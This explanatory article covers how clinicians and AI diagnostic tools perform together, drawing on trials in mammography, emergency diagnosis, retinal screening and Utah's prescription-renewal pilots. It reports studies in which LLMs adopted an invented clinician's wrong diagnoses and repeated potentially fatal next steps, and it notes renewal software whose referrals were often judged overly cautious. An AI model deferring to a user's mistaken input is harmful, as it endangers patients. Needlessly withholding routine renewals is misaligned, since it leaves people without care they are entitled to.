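Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, argued in his book *A Giant Leap* that doctors aided by AI would provide the best care and that AI alone would be medicine's "economy class". In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, a reply to Emanuel and colleagues, Wachter (2026) concedes that AI will learn to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary of the problem, which many doctors had considered a distinctly human skill. He objects that they neglect what doctors contribute beyond diagnosing and choosing treatments, and how much patients will continue to value it. He adds that reasonable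 people can disagree about how much of medicine this contribution makes up.

How much a patient needs from a doctor probably varies from one decision to the next. Someone who wants acne cream may need little beyond the right prescription. The breathless woman in the invented case needs much more, because she has to decide whether to leave her husband alone for a night.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji questions whether the evidence measures the right thing, since decades of work on healthcare quality have shown that doing better on a measurable step doesn't always help patients. In a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, an LLM improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce treatment failures. A better score on one of the five tasks is therefore not enough to show that patients benefit, though the trial tested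 clinicians with AI and can't show that AI alone would have failed too.

### When a clinician's review improves on the tool

Whether review helps depends on three numbers, all of which a hospital can estimate by giving clinicians some wrong outputs:

- *a*, how often the tool is right
- *f*, how often the clinician spoils a right answer
- *c*, how often the clinician corrects a wrong one

The pair gets a case right if the tool was right and the clinician left its answer alone, or if the tool was wrong and the clinician corrected it:

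Accuracy of the pair = *a* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

This is the formula for overall accuracy from the section on testing, written so that the two ways of changing an answer are visible. The pair beats the tool only when corrected answers outnumber spoiled ones, which means that (1 − *a*) × *c* must be larger than *a* × *f*. Rearranged, the condition is:

*c* ÷ *f* > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

Suppose a clinician changes 5% of an AI tool's right answers to wrong ones and corrects 50% of its wrong answers. The table shows the results when she reviews 10,000 cases from tools of different accuracy.

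| Tool's accuracy | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 1,000 | 86% |
| 90% | 450 | 500 | 90.5% |
| 95% | 475 | 250 | 92.75% |
| 99.9% | 500 | 5 | 95% |

The clinician is equally careful in every row. Her review makes the 90% tool's answers slightly more accurate and the 95% tool's less accurate, because a better tool gives her fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to change by mistake. At these rates, her review stops helping once the tool is right about 91% of the time.

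In an interview with Southwick, Emanuel used the figure of 99.9% accuracy to explain why doctors who correct a very good AI are more likely to introduce an error than to remove one. The formula supports this, because a clinician who caught half of that tool's errors would still lower overall accuracy by changing more than about one in 2,000 of its right answers to wrong ones.

Real reviewers may do worse than the clinician in the table. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category in about 18% of cases where the suggestion was right, and the correct one in about 45% of cases where it was wrong. At those rates, their review would improve accuracy only if the tool was right less than 72% of the time. For the inexperienced group, the limit is about 49%. These limits are low partly because the experiment counted any wrong category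 as an error, even one adjacent to the correct category on the scale.

A clinician using an AI tool can be less accurate than the tool alone but still more accurate than she would be unaided. If the clinician in the table is right 85% of the time on her own, using a tool that is right 95% of the time raises her accuracy to 92.75%. Where the law or hospital policy doesn't allow the tool to decide alone, the relevant comparison is with the unaided clinician.

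The broadest evidence on pairing people with AI comes from Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. As Medical Economics reports, pairing improved results when the people were better than the AI. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance compared with the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform either the AI alone or the best clinicians. The formula predicts this pattern but allows for exceptions. A person who is worse than the tool overall can still improve its results if they catch enough of its errors and leave its right answers alone.

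The best-known medical example, now mainly of historical interest, is a study by Goh and colleagues (2024), who asked physicians to work through diagnostic vignettes with or without access to GPT-4. Sánchez reports that physicians with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that such results contradict what researchers call the fundamental theorem of informatics, that a person with a computer will outperform either alone.

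Goh and colleagues gave their doctors access to a chatbot but did not show them its answer to review. A doctor who asked it a narrow question might never have seen the reasoning behind its 92% score. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* adds that many participants in studies of this kind had never used an advanced chatbot. People often cite the 16-point gap as proof that doctors override good advice, but it is better evidence that access alone is a poor way to pass on a model's knowledge.

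### How accurate the models are at the start of a case

A hospital needs to estimate *a* from cases like those the tool will handle. Two 2026 studies seem to disagree about how well LLMs perform when a patient has just arrived and little is known.

In *Science* in April, Brodeur and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1-preview model with two attending doctors, using the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. They made the comparison at three points: triage, first contact with a physician, and admission. The model gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it 67% of the time, compared with 55% and 50% for the doctors, according to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*. That is about nine more of the 76 cases than the better doctor. Two physicians graded the answers without knowing which came from the model. The model's lead was widest at triage.

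In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, one of the study's researchers, says it confirms the model's diagnostic ability on real clinical data but doesn't show that using the model would improve care. Decisions in an emergency department are often about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. The model also worked only from text, whereas Rodman can examine a patient, hear the hesitation in their voice and phone other people for information. He sees the model as a second pair of eyes that could warn doctors when they are going wrong.

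Rao and colleagues, also writing in April, reached a more pessimistic conclusion after giving 21 LLMs 29 published cases in stages, starting with basics such as age and symptoms, then adding examination findings and test results. With all the information, the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time. But every model failed to produce an adequate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*.

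Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest overall, at 64%, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for highest, at 78%. Newer models generally did better than older ones, and developers have since replaced even the best models tested, so the failure rate is a poor guide to current models. The study also did not compare the models with doctors, who might have failed many of the same cases.

Much of the disagreement may come from what each study counted as success. Brodeur and colleagues looked for the right diagnosis, while Rao and colleagues judged whether the whole list of possible diagnoses was appropriate. An assistant that lists a COPD flare-up, pneumonia and heart failure for every breathless patient will often include the right diagnosis, but the list is still inadequate if it omits a blood clot in the lung. A hospital considering letting a tool work alone where patients first arrive should use the stricter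 standard, because the omitted disease may be the one that kills the patient.

### What the formula leaves out

**Unequal harms.** The formula counts every error equally, but some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the emergency department's assistant decides which of 10,000 breathless patients to scan for a clot, and is right 95% of the time. At the rates in the table, doctors reviewing its decisions would turn 475 right answers into wrong ones and correct 250 wrong ones. If every new error were an unnecessary scan and every correction found a missed clot, review would be worthwhile as long as missing a clot was at least about twice as bad as an unnecessary scan, and it is much worse than that. But if the new errors were cancelled scans that patients needed, review could lead to deaths. Testers should therefore measure *f* and *c* separately for each kind of error. The hospital could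 then let any doctor add a scan but require a second opinion before cancelling one.

**Facts missing from the record.** Software may not have all the facts a doctor needs. The breathless patient's knee replacement, for example, appears only in a letter that the software didn't process. Emanuel and colleagues compare medicine with chess, in which computers playing alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers by 2017, but both sides in a chess game can see the whole board. A tool tested on vignettes that mention every operation will look more accurate than it is on the ward, and the test will miss the errors that a doctor can correct by asking one question.

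Doctors may not keep this advantage. A chatbot can also ask about recent surgery, and AMIE took better histories than physicians did, at least from simulated patients. So for each decision, the hospital should ask which facts matter and who can obtain them. Sometimes that person is a pharmacist. In an example from Drug Topics (2026), someone asks an AI service to renew lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. The pharmacist can measure the patient's blood pressure, which the software can't do.

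The formula assumes that each case has a right answer, but for some decisions the right answer depends on the patient's values. If the breathless woman has a clot, the drugs that treat it could make her old ulcer bleed, and another patient with the same scan might reasonably make a different choice about treatment.

Care can also differ when the diagnosis is the same, and a test of diagnostic accuracy would not measure that difference. In *The Most Important Thing AI Can't Do in Medicine*, Chida (2026) recalls seeing a patient with abdominal pain as a medical student and diagnosing irritable bowel syndrome. Her supervisor asked the same questions and also thought it was the most likely cause. But he noticed that the patient was looking at the floor, and asked what was worrying her. The patient's sister had just learned that she had advanced colon cancer. He and the patient spent 15 minutes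 discussing the sister, the patient's fears and her future screening.

The formula treats *f* and *c* as fixed, but both depend on what the clinician sees, when she sees it, how much time she has and which cases she reviews. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time overall and marks a fifth of its cases as uncertain. It is right in 80% of the uncertain cases and 98.75% of the rest. If the clinician in the table reviews everything, overall accuracy falls to 92.75%. If she reviews only the uncertain cases, accuracy rises from 80% to 86% on those cases and from 95% to 96.2% overall.

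Sending uncertain cases to a clinician is better than using the tool alone or having a clinician check everything, so a hospital doesn't have to choose one arrangement for all its patients. But this approach fails if the tool is confidently wrong. For example, an assistant that never processed a letter about a patient's knee has no basis for marking the case as uncertain.

### A pair that finds more breast cancers

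The strongest evidence for combining a clinician with an AI tool comes from MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial. Researchers randomly assigned women in the national screening programme to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. Sánchez describes three analyses that answered different questions.

The first covered 80,033 women and checked that the new method was safe enough to continue. It found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.1 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

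The second covered all 105,934 women. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, a relative increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). It also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Dropping one of the two readers would have cut it by 50%, so the software replaced most of the second radiologist's reading.

The third analysis counted "interval" cancers, which are found between screening appointments, because finding more cancers at screening is less impressive if just as many women still develop a lump before their next appointment. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This showed that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse, but did not show that it was better. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75, compared with 89) and fewer that were larger than two centimetres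 or otherwise advanced (38, compared with 48). Sensitivity was higher with AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

AI-supported reading found 14 more cancers per 10,000 women at screening but prevented at most a few interval cancers per 10,000. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have caused trouble, in which case treating them was needless. The trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it can't show how many there were of each kind.

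MASAI had no group in which AI alone read the mammograms, so it doesn't show whether the remaining radiologist improves on the software. Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology because AI alone hasn't reliably beaten doctors there. For now, there is good evidence for replacing much of the second reading in screening with AI, but MASAI doesn't provide evidence for removing the last radiologist.

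### Decisions already handed over

Autonomous retinal screening for diabetic eye disease is the clearest case of a decision that clinicians have handed to software. In the trial of 900 people mentioned earlier, the software met targets set in advance for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

This decision suits an AI tool because the question is narrow, a photograph holds most of the relevant information, and a positive result leads to an examination by a specialist, who can correct a false alarm. A missed case is more serious because the patient goes home reassured. In the trial, the tool missed about one in eight people who had the disease.

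Whether software should make a screening decision depends on what would happen without it. Imagine a clinic where 200 patients have the disease. A specialist would catch 95% of cases, but only 60% of patients attend the appointment, so the specialist finds 114. If the clinic photographs everyone during a routine visit, software that catches 87% of cases finds about 174. A less accurate test can find more disease because more people take it. If nearly everyone saw the specialist, the software would find fewer cases than the specialist.

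The American government may soon make this kind of screening easier to pay for. In July 2026 it proposed a new Medicare payment category for software that provides a clinical service, including retinal screening, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

**Renewing prescriptions in Utah.** Utah's scheme with Doctronic has attracted more controversy, although doctors were still reviewing every renewal in August 2026. A patient answers questions online, and the software checks their prescription history and decides whether to renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug or change a dose. The scheme covers about 190 drugs and excludes controlled substances and injections. Doctronic initially charged $4 a renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

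The argument for the scheme is that people go without medicines they need because getting a renewal is a nuisance. The Utah Medical Licensing Board replied that renewal is more than a clerical task, since it can require a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects and new drug interactions. In April the board wrote to the state's Department of Commerce, asking for the scheme to be suspended and complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Officials refused but set up a joint working group with the board.

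Results from the first five months appeared in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest, which a second physician then reviewed and usually approved. At least one of the two physicians approved the renewal in 97% of cases. Physicians considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

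At that rate, two physicians would have held back seven or eight of every 250 renewals the software approved. Once the software sends renewals directly, those seven or eight would reach a pharmacist unless something else stopped them. How much that matters depends on the drugs involved. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the licensing board, describes the risk in the disagreements as generally mild.

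These figures measure agreement, which is a weak substitute for accuracy. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information that the software had gathered. If its questions missed a new rash, the reviewer wouldn't have known about it. Agreement can also understate the software's accuracy, because a reviewer's mistake counts against the software when the software is right. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

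Utah has tightened its terms for Doctronic. The company could originally move to the next phase after 250 prescriptions in total, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It now needs 250 within each group of drugs, and the office's approval. In the next phase, the software may send renewals straight to a pharmacist, who can refer any of them to a physician. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. The agreement's first term ran to October 2026, and the office must make a new decision for it to continue beyond then.

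Utah's newer schemes use firmer conditions. Before Nolla's acne software can send prescriptions without prior review, it must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a rule that blocks patients such as those who are pregnant or under 18. The second condition is more useful because a hard stop has a clear right answer that doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion, and because hard stops cover the patients whom a wrong prescription could hurt most.

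### Sorting decisions by evidence and harm

Wachter's book suggests judging each use of AI by its feasibility and risk, according to Hindustan Times. Utah's AI office applies a similar rule and is less willing to test uses where a wrong answer would be more harmful or harder to undo. Together, these criteria give a rough way to assign decisions.

| | Errors are mild, or someone will catch them in time | Errors can do serious harm before anyone notices |
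|---|---|---|
| **Good evidence that the tool matches or beats clinicians at this task** | Tool alone, with regular checks on a sample | Tool and clinician together, with review concentrated on the cases where it helps |
| **Little or no such evidence** | Clinician with the tool, while the hospital gathers evidence | Clinician decides, and forms a view before seeing the tool's output |

Retinal screening belongs in the top left if patients return regularly, because a later screening can catch a missed case. Mammography belongs in the top right. Prescription renewals belong in different places, because a mistake with flecainide could be far more dangerous than one with a mild skin cream.

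Evidence can show that a decision is more feasible, which moves it up the table, but it can't lower the risk, which would move it to the left. Wachter described diagnosis as high in risk and low in feasibility. The results of Brodeur and colleagues suggest that it is becoming more feasible, but a missed clot is still just as dangerous. To lower the risk, a hospital has to change what happens after an error, for example by phoning all patients the morning after it sends them home.

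The breathless woman's visit involves several decisions that belong in different parts of the table. Software can measure the intervals on her heart tracing by itself if it has proved accurate and a doctor will look at the tracing anyway. The doctor should list the possible diagnoses before seeing the assistant's list, at least until there is evidence that the assistant rarely omits a dangerous one. If the assistant then suggests a scan that the doctor hadn't considered, the doctor should need a good reason to refuse it. The decisions about whether to accept the risk of bleeding and whether to spend the night in hospital don't belong anywhere in the table, because no test can score the answers as right or wrong. The patient has to make those decisions with someone who can explain the possible downsides of each choice.

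## Designing the workflow to preserve independent thinking

If a doctor lists the possible diagnoses before she sees the AI assistant's list, the assistant can't shape her first impression. A hospital can also decide whether the assistant is given her opinion, how its reliability is shown, how many options it offers and whether it explains them. Researchers have tested all of these choices, and some designs that seem likely to protect independent thinking did little or nothing to protect it.

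### Who goes first

A doctor who answers before seeing the software's suggestion has to do her own reasoning, and any disagreement gives her a reason to look again. But the suggestion may be more useful while she is still open to it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards.

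Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders. They gave 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, an hour to work through up to six vignettes with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Doctors in the AI-first group saw the software's diagnoses and suggested next steps before writing their own. Doctors in the AI-second group wrote their answers first, using ordinary references such as PubMed. They then pasted the case and their answers into the software, read its analysis, and revised or kept what they had written.

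The software could also compare the two opinions in a table that showed, for each diagnosis, whether the doctor, the AI or both had proposed it, and gave a short critique with the evidence for and against. In the running example, a doctor who had asked about surgery and suspected a clot would see pulmonary embolism marked as her suggestion alone, with the knee replacement listed as evidence for it. She could question the software about any row. The AI-second group saw this table automatically, while the AI-first group could choose to see it.

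| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references | 75% |
| Doctors with AI second | 82% |
| Doctors with AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did better with the AI than doctors did without it. The 3-point difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers called "clinically actionable" decisions, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

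The trial can't show which order is safer, although that looks like a reason to let the AI go first. In the AI-second group, the actionable score rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the AI's answer and fell in 12, or about 8%. Nobody can calculate the same figure for the AI-first group, because those doctors never gave an unaided answer for comparison.

The software also performed well on these cases, and the researchers planted no errors, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when the tool is badly wrong. As an invented example, suppose that when a tool is right, 90% of doctors who see its answer first reach the right diagnosis, compared with 86% of those who commit to their own answer first. When the tool is wrong, 40% of the first group and 60% of the second reach the right diagnosis.

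| How often the tool is wrong | Accuracy with AI first | Accuracy with doctor first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87.5% | 84.7% |
| 25% | 77.5% | 79.5% |

The two orders perform equally well when the tool is wrong in one case in six. AI first would do better in a trial where the tool made fewer errors, even though doctors in that group were much worse at catching them.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care doctors to diagnose skin conditions from 12 photographs each, with an AI that was wrong on two or three of them. Final accuracy was about the same whether doctors saw the AI's suggestion before or after making their own diagnosis. But when they saw it before, more doctors were right only on the images that the AI also got right. This increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, when the AI gave written explanations. Xu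 and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion.

Their measure probably exaggerates how much the doctors deferred. Working alone, the doctors ranked the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time, so many would have got the two or three misleading images wrong anyway. Making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's doesn't fully protect doctors from being misled. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists did this and still sometimes switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one.

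Whether the doctor should answer before or after seeing the tool's output depends on how often the tool is wrong about the hospital's own patients and how much harm those errors do. Until a hospital knows this, asking the doctor to answer first is the more cautious choice for a diagnosis that could be fatal if missed.

### Keeping the second opinion independent

When the doctor answers first, the software may copy her diagnoses. Everett and colleagues instructed their software to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but it received both in the same message. They later checked 58 cases from two of the vignettes. The software's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had been given her answers, and in 3% when it hadn't.

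The AI-second group may have done slightly worse partly because its doctors were getting back some of their own ideas. The software also failed to show the comparison table in 10% of that group's cases. So the trial compared a good version of AI first with a flawed version of AI second.

Copying is dangerous because doctors can mistake it for confirmation. If the doctor in the running example enters a COPD flare-up, pneumonia and heart failure, and the assistant returns the same three, she may think two independent opinions have ruled out a clot.

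*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases. Each version first worked on a case alone, then received the same case with an invented clinician's list of diagnoses that left out the right one. With the list, 14 of the 21 versions became significantly less likely to include the right diagnosis. Across all 21, the rate of including it fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points.

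Results varied widely around this average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without extended reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points with it. Newer models released since then may be harder to mislead, but a hospital can find out only by testing the model it uses.

The models also repeated the invented clinician's wrong next steps. Even GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting repeated about a quarter of those that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal.

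Hiding the doctor's opinion from the software also has a drawback. When Lopez and colleagues supplied an expert's list that contained the right diagnosis, all 21 versions improved, by an average of 20.4 points. Much of that may have been copying, and a doctor who already had the right answer would learn nothing new from it. But some of it may have come from better reasoning, and a doctor's findings can certainly help. The assistant needs to be told that the patient had a knee replacement, even if it doesn't need the doctor's conclusion from it.

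A hospital can preserve the software's independence in several ways:

- **Separate the two analyses.** The software analyses the findings before it receives the doctor's diagnosis, and keeps its answer hidden until she has entered hers. It can then compare the two.
- **State the uncertainty.** In tests on three models, telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered the accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of good input.
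- **Ask repeatedly.** Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, though at many times the computing cost.

The first option is the simplest and doesn't rely on the model following an instruction to ignore what it has read. But a model that reads the whole record may still encounter a clinician's opinion. If the triage note says "known COPD, probable flare-up", the model starts from the same first impression as the doctor.

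### The cost of making doctors commit first

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that make people think before they can accept a tool's advice. The software may hide its output until the doctor enters an answer, impose a short delay, or show its advice only on request. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that, in earlier research, cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but took more effort.

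Some of that effort is time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI-second group took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Among doctors who followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds. At that rate, a doctor who saw 20 patients in a shift would need about another half hour, which might leave her less time with patients.

People also try to avoid extra steps. Six of the 43 doctors in the AI-second group didn't follow the procedure in every case, even though they were paid volunteers with a facilitator on hand. Some pasted in the vignette without their own answers. Nobody in the AI-first group did the same. On a busy night, a doctor who has to fill in a box before she can see the assistant's list may type "breathless" and press enter, and the hospital's records would then show an independent opinion that she never formed.

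The doctors didn't seem to resent the procedure, since about 95% of each group said they would use the tool in their daily work. But they were volunteers who used it for only an hour. Doctors could become more annoyed over months, particularly if they have to enter an answer for a sprained ankle as well as for chest pain.

Committing to an answer can also make people reluctant to change it. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment answered before seeing the AI's rating, and when the AI disagreed, they kept far more wrong answers than right ones. Cognitive forcing may therefore do more harm than good when the tool is much better than the doctor at the task.

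Time pressure makes the choice harder. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, reports that automation bias in its purest form occurred about 7% of the time. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent, but seemed to make its effects on performance worse. This evidence is tentative because the number of cases was small, but it suggests that a hospital shouldn't drop the forced step everywhere as soon as the department gets busy. It could keep the step for a few dangerous symptoms, such as breathlessness and chest pain, and drop it for the rest.

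The information the doctor enters at this step should also be useful. She could enter the most likely diagnosis and the most dangerous one she hasn't yet ruled out, which would take seconds to type. For the breathless patient, the second entry prompts the doctor to think of a clot.

### Showing when to doubt the tool

A doctor can't check every output with equal care, so it would help to know which ones are most likely to be wrong. Many tools display their overall accuracy, but a figure like "90% accurate" is the same for every patient, so it doesn't help her decide which outputs to check more closely.

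*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 272 people saw one of five kinds of information about an AI's performance. Seeing how the AI had performed on similar earlier cases improved their decisions, while seeing its overall accuracy did not. The information about similar cases helped most when the AI was confident but wrong. Participants who made better decisions didn't report understanding the system any better, which is another reason not to judge a design by asking users whether it helped.

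In the running example, suppose the assistant is right for 90% of patients overall, but was right for only 33 of the last 50 whose records included scanned letters. A doctor who sees "33 of 50" beside the list has a reason to open the letters. The display should give the counts as well as a percentage, because 4 of 6 is a similar percentage but very weak evidence. Someone also has to decide which patients count as similar. A system that matched patients only by age and symptoms would miss the problem with the letters.

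Qazi and colleagues tested a different signal with 72 doctors already trained in using AI. The doctors worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, and a score and traffic light for each recommendation. The score and traffic light were based on the average rating from three LLMs from different families.

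The group with the extra information scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The gain is useful if the true effect is near the middle of that range, but small if it is near the bottom. Flawed suggestions lowered doctors' scores by 14 points in the same research group's earlier trial, although that trial used a different model.

The doctors saw both signals together, so the trial can't show which one helped. Gurney and colleagues' results suggest the traffic light did, because only the traffic light changed from case to case. The score also covers vignettes with and without errors, so doctors may have gained partly by accepting more good advice.

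The traffic light may work less well in a hospital, because errors that arise naturally are more likely to be shared between models. The researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other three models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. If none of the four models has the letter about the knee replacement, all of them may approve a list that omits a clot, and the doctor will see a green light.

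People can find such agreement persuasive even when it doesn't make the AI more likely to be right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI that assessed both photographs and written specifications. Some of them could see whether the two assessments agreed. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, but seeing agreement made people more likely to follow it. Seeing disagreement didn't change their decisions. A hospital should therefore measure how often its tool shows agreement on a wrong answer, and whether doctors still catch those errors.

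A tool can also withhold uncertain predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians using such a tool with clinicians using an ordinary AI. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which clinicians miss a condition that is present. This may be because clinicians treat a blank as reassurance. A tool that withholds a prediction should at least display "not assessed", so that nobody mistakes a missing prediction for a normal result.

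### One recommendation or several

An AI tool that offers several options might keep the doctor thinking, because she has to choose between them. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 228 American critical care physicians, who had to decide what doses of fluid and blood-pressure-raising drugs to give patients with sepsis. The researchers chose complex cases, in which their AI often gave poor advice, and five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment in advance.

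| What the physicians saw | Chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. None of the three groups given AI advice differed significantly from physicians working without it, so the experiment doesn't show that the AI helped. It is still evidence against the idea that vaguer advice is safer.

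When the single recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as slightly less fluid. These treatments were usually better than those further from the recommendation. A few physicians said the recommendation had made them reconsider the patient, while several who saw conflicting options found them confusing. Warnings could also mislead physicians. When the AI wrongly advised against good treatments, 4.1% of physicians chose them, compared with 15.5% of those who received no advice.

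Spitzer and colleagues found a similar problem with lists of diagnoses, although physicians often can't make a small change to a diagnosis as they can to a dose. They asked 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from scans and short descriptions. A control group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answers in one of three formats. The last column covers cases in which both the AI's leading diagnosis and its explanation were wrong.

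| Format | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first diagnosis | 2.5 points | 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The 80% figure is striking, but it rests on few cases, and the AI didn't make the same errors in each format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop looking for a sixth option because a list of five looks complete. The assistant in the running example has this fault.

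An emergency doctor seeing a breathless patient needs to consider several possible diagnoses, so a single confident answer from an AI assistant could be worse than a list. It would be safer for her to write her own short list first and for the assistant then to show only the diagnoses she left out, so that its suggestions add to her list without limiting it.

### Explanations that a clinician can check

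An explanation should help a doctor judge whether to believe the tool. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning did this, because radiologists who saw it were the most accurate, scoring 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

But their figures for wrong answers only partly support this. Radiologists followed wrong advice much less often with step-by-step reasoning than with a list, but about as often as with hardly any explanation (30% and 31%). GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, which by itself would improve the radiologists' results. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted for this statistically. It disappeared when they looked only at cases where the AI was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, though that excluded many of the cases where the format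 could have mattered most.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reported a more discouraging result with image explanations. Clinicians from hospitals in 13 American states saw AI predictions with or without an explanation. A normal model with explanations improved their accuracy by 4.4 points, but deliberately biased models made them much less accurate.

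The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians became less accurate when they used a biased model, and that seeing explanations didn't restore their accuracy. The explanations showed that the model was responding to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

The two studies used very different kinds of explanation. A written reason contains claims about the patient, such as "there is no history of recent surgery", which a doctor can check by asking. A highlighted area on an X-ray shows only which part of the image influenced the model's prediction. If the highlighted area is bone, the clinician has to recognise this, know that bone density is irrelevant to the diagnosis, and conclude that the prediction is suspect. Spitzer and colleagues also tested radiologists on scans, their own speciality, whereas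 Jabbour and colleagues tested general hospital clinicians.

The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Neither shows that explanations gave much protection against wrong advice, compared with little or no explanation. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and only to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction.

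Explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing. Xu and colleagues asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles. When the AI was wrong, its advice lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points without an explanation and by 21.1 points with one written by an LLM. When the AI was right, its advice raised their accuracy by 8.6 points without the LLM's explanation and by 13.4 points with it. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says the same explanation "can help an expert and mislead a beginner". Primary care doctors, who did a different task, were harder to mislead than the public, and medical students who did the doctors' task relied on the AI more than the doctors did.

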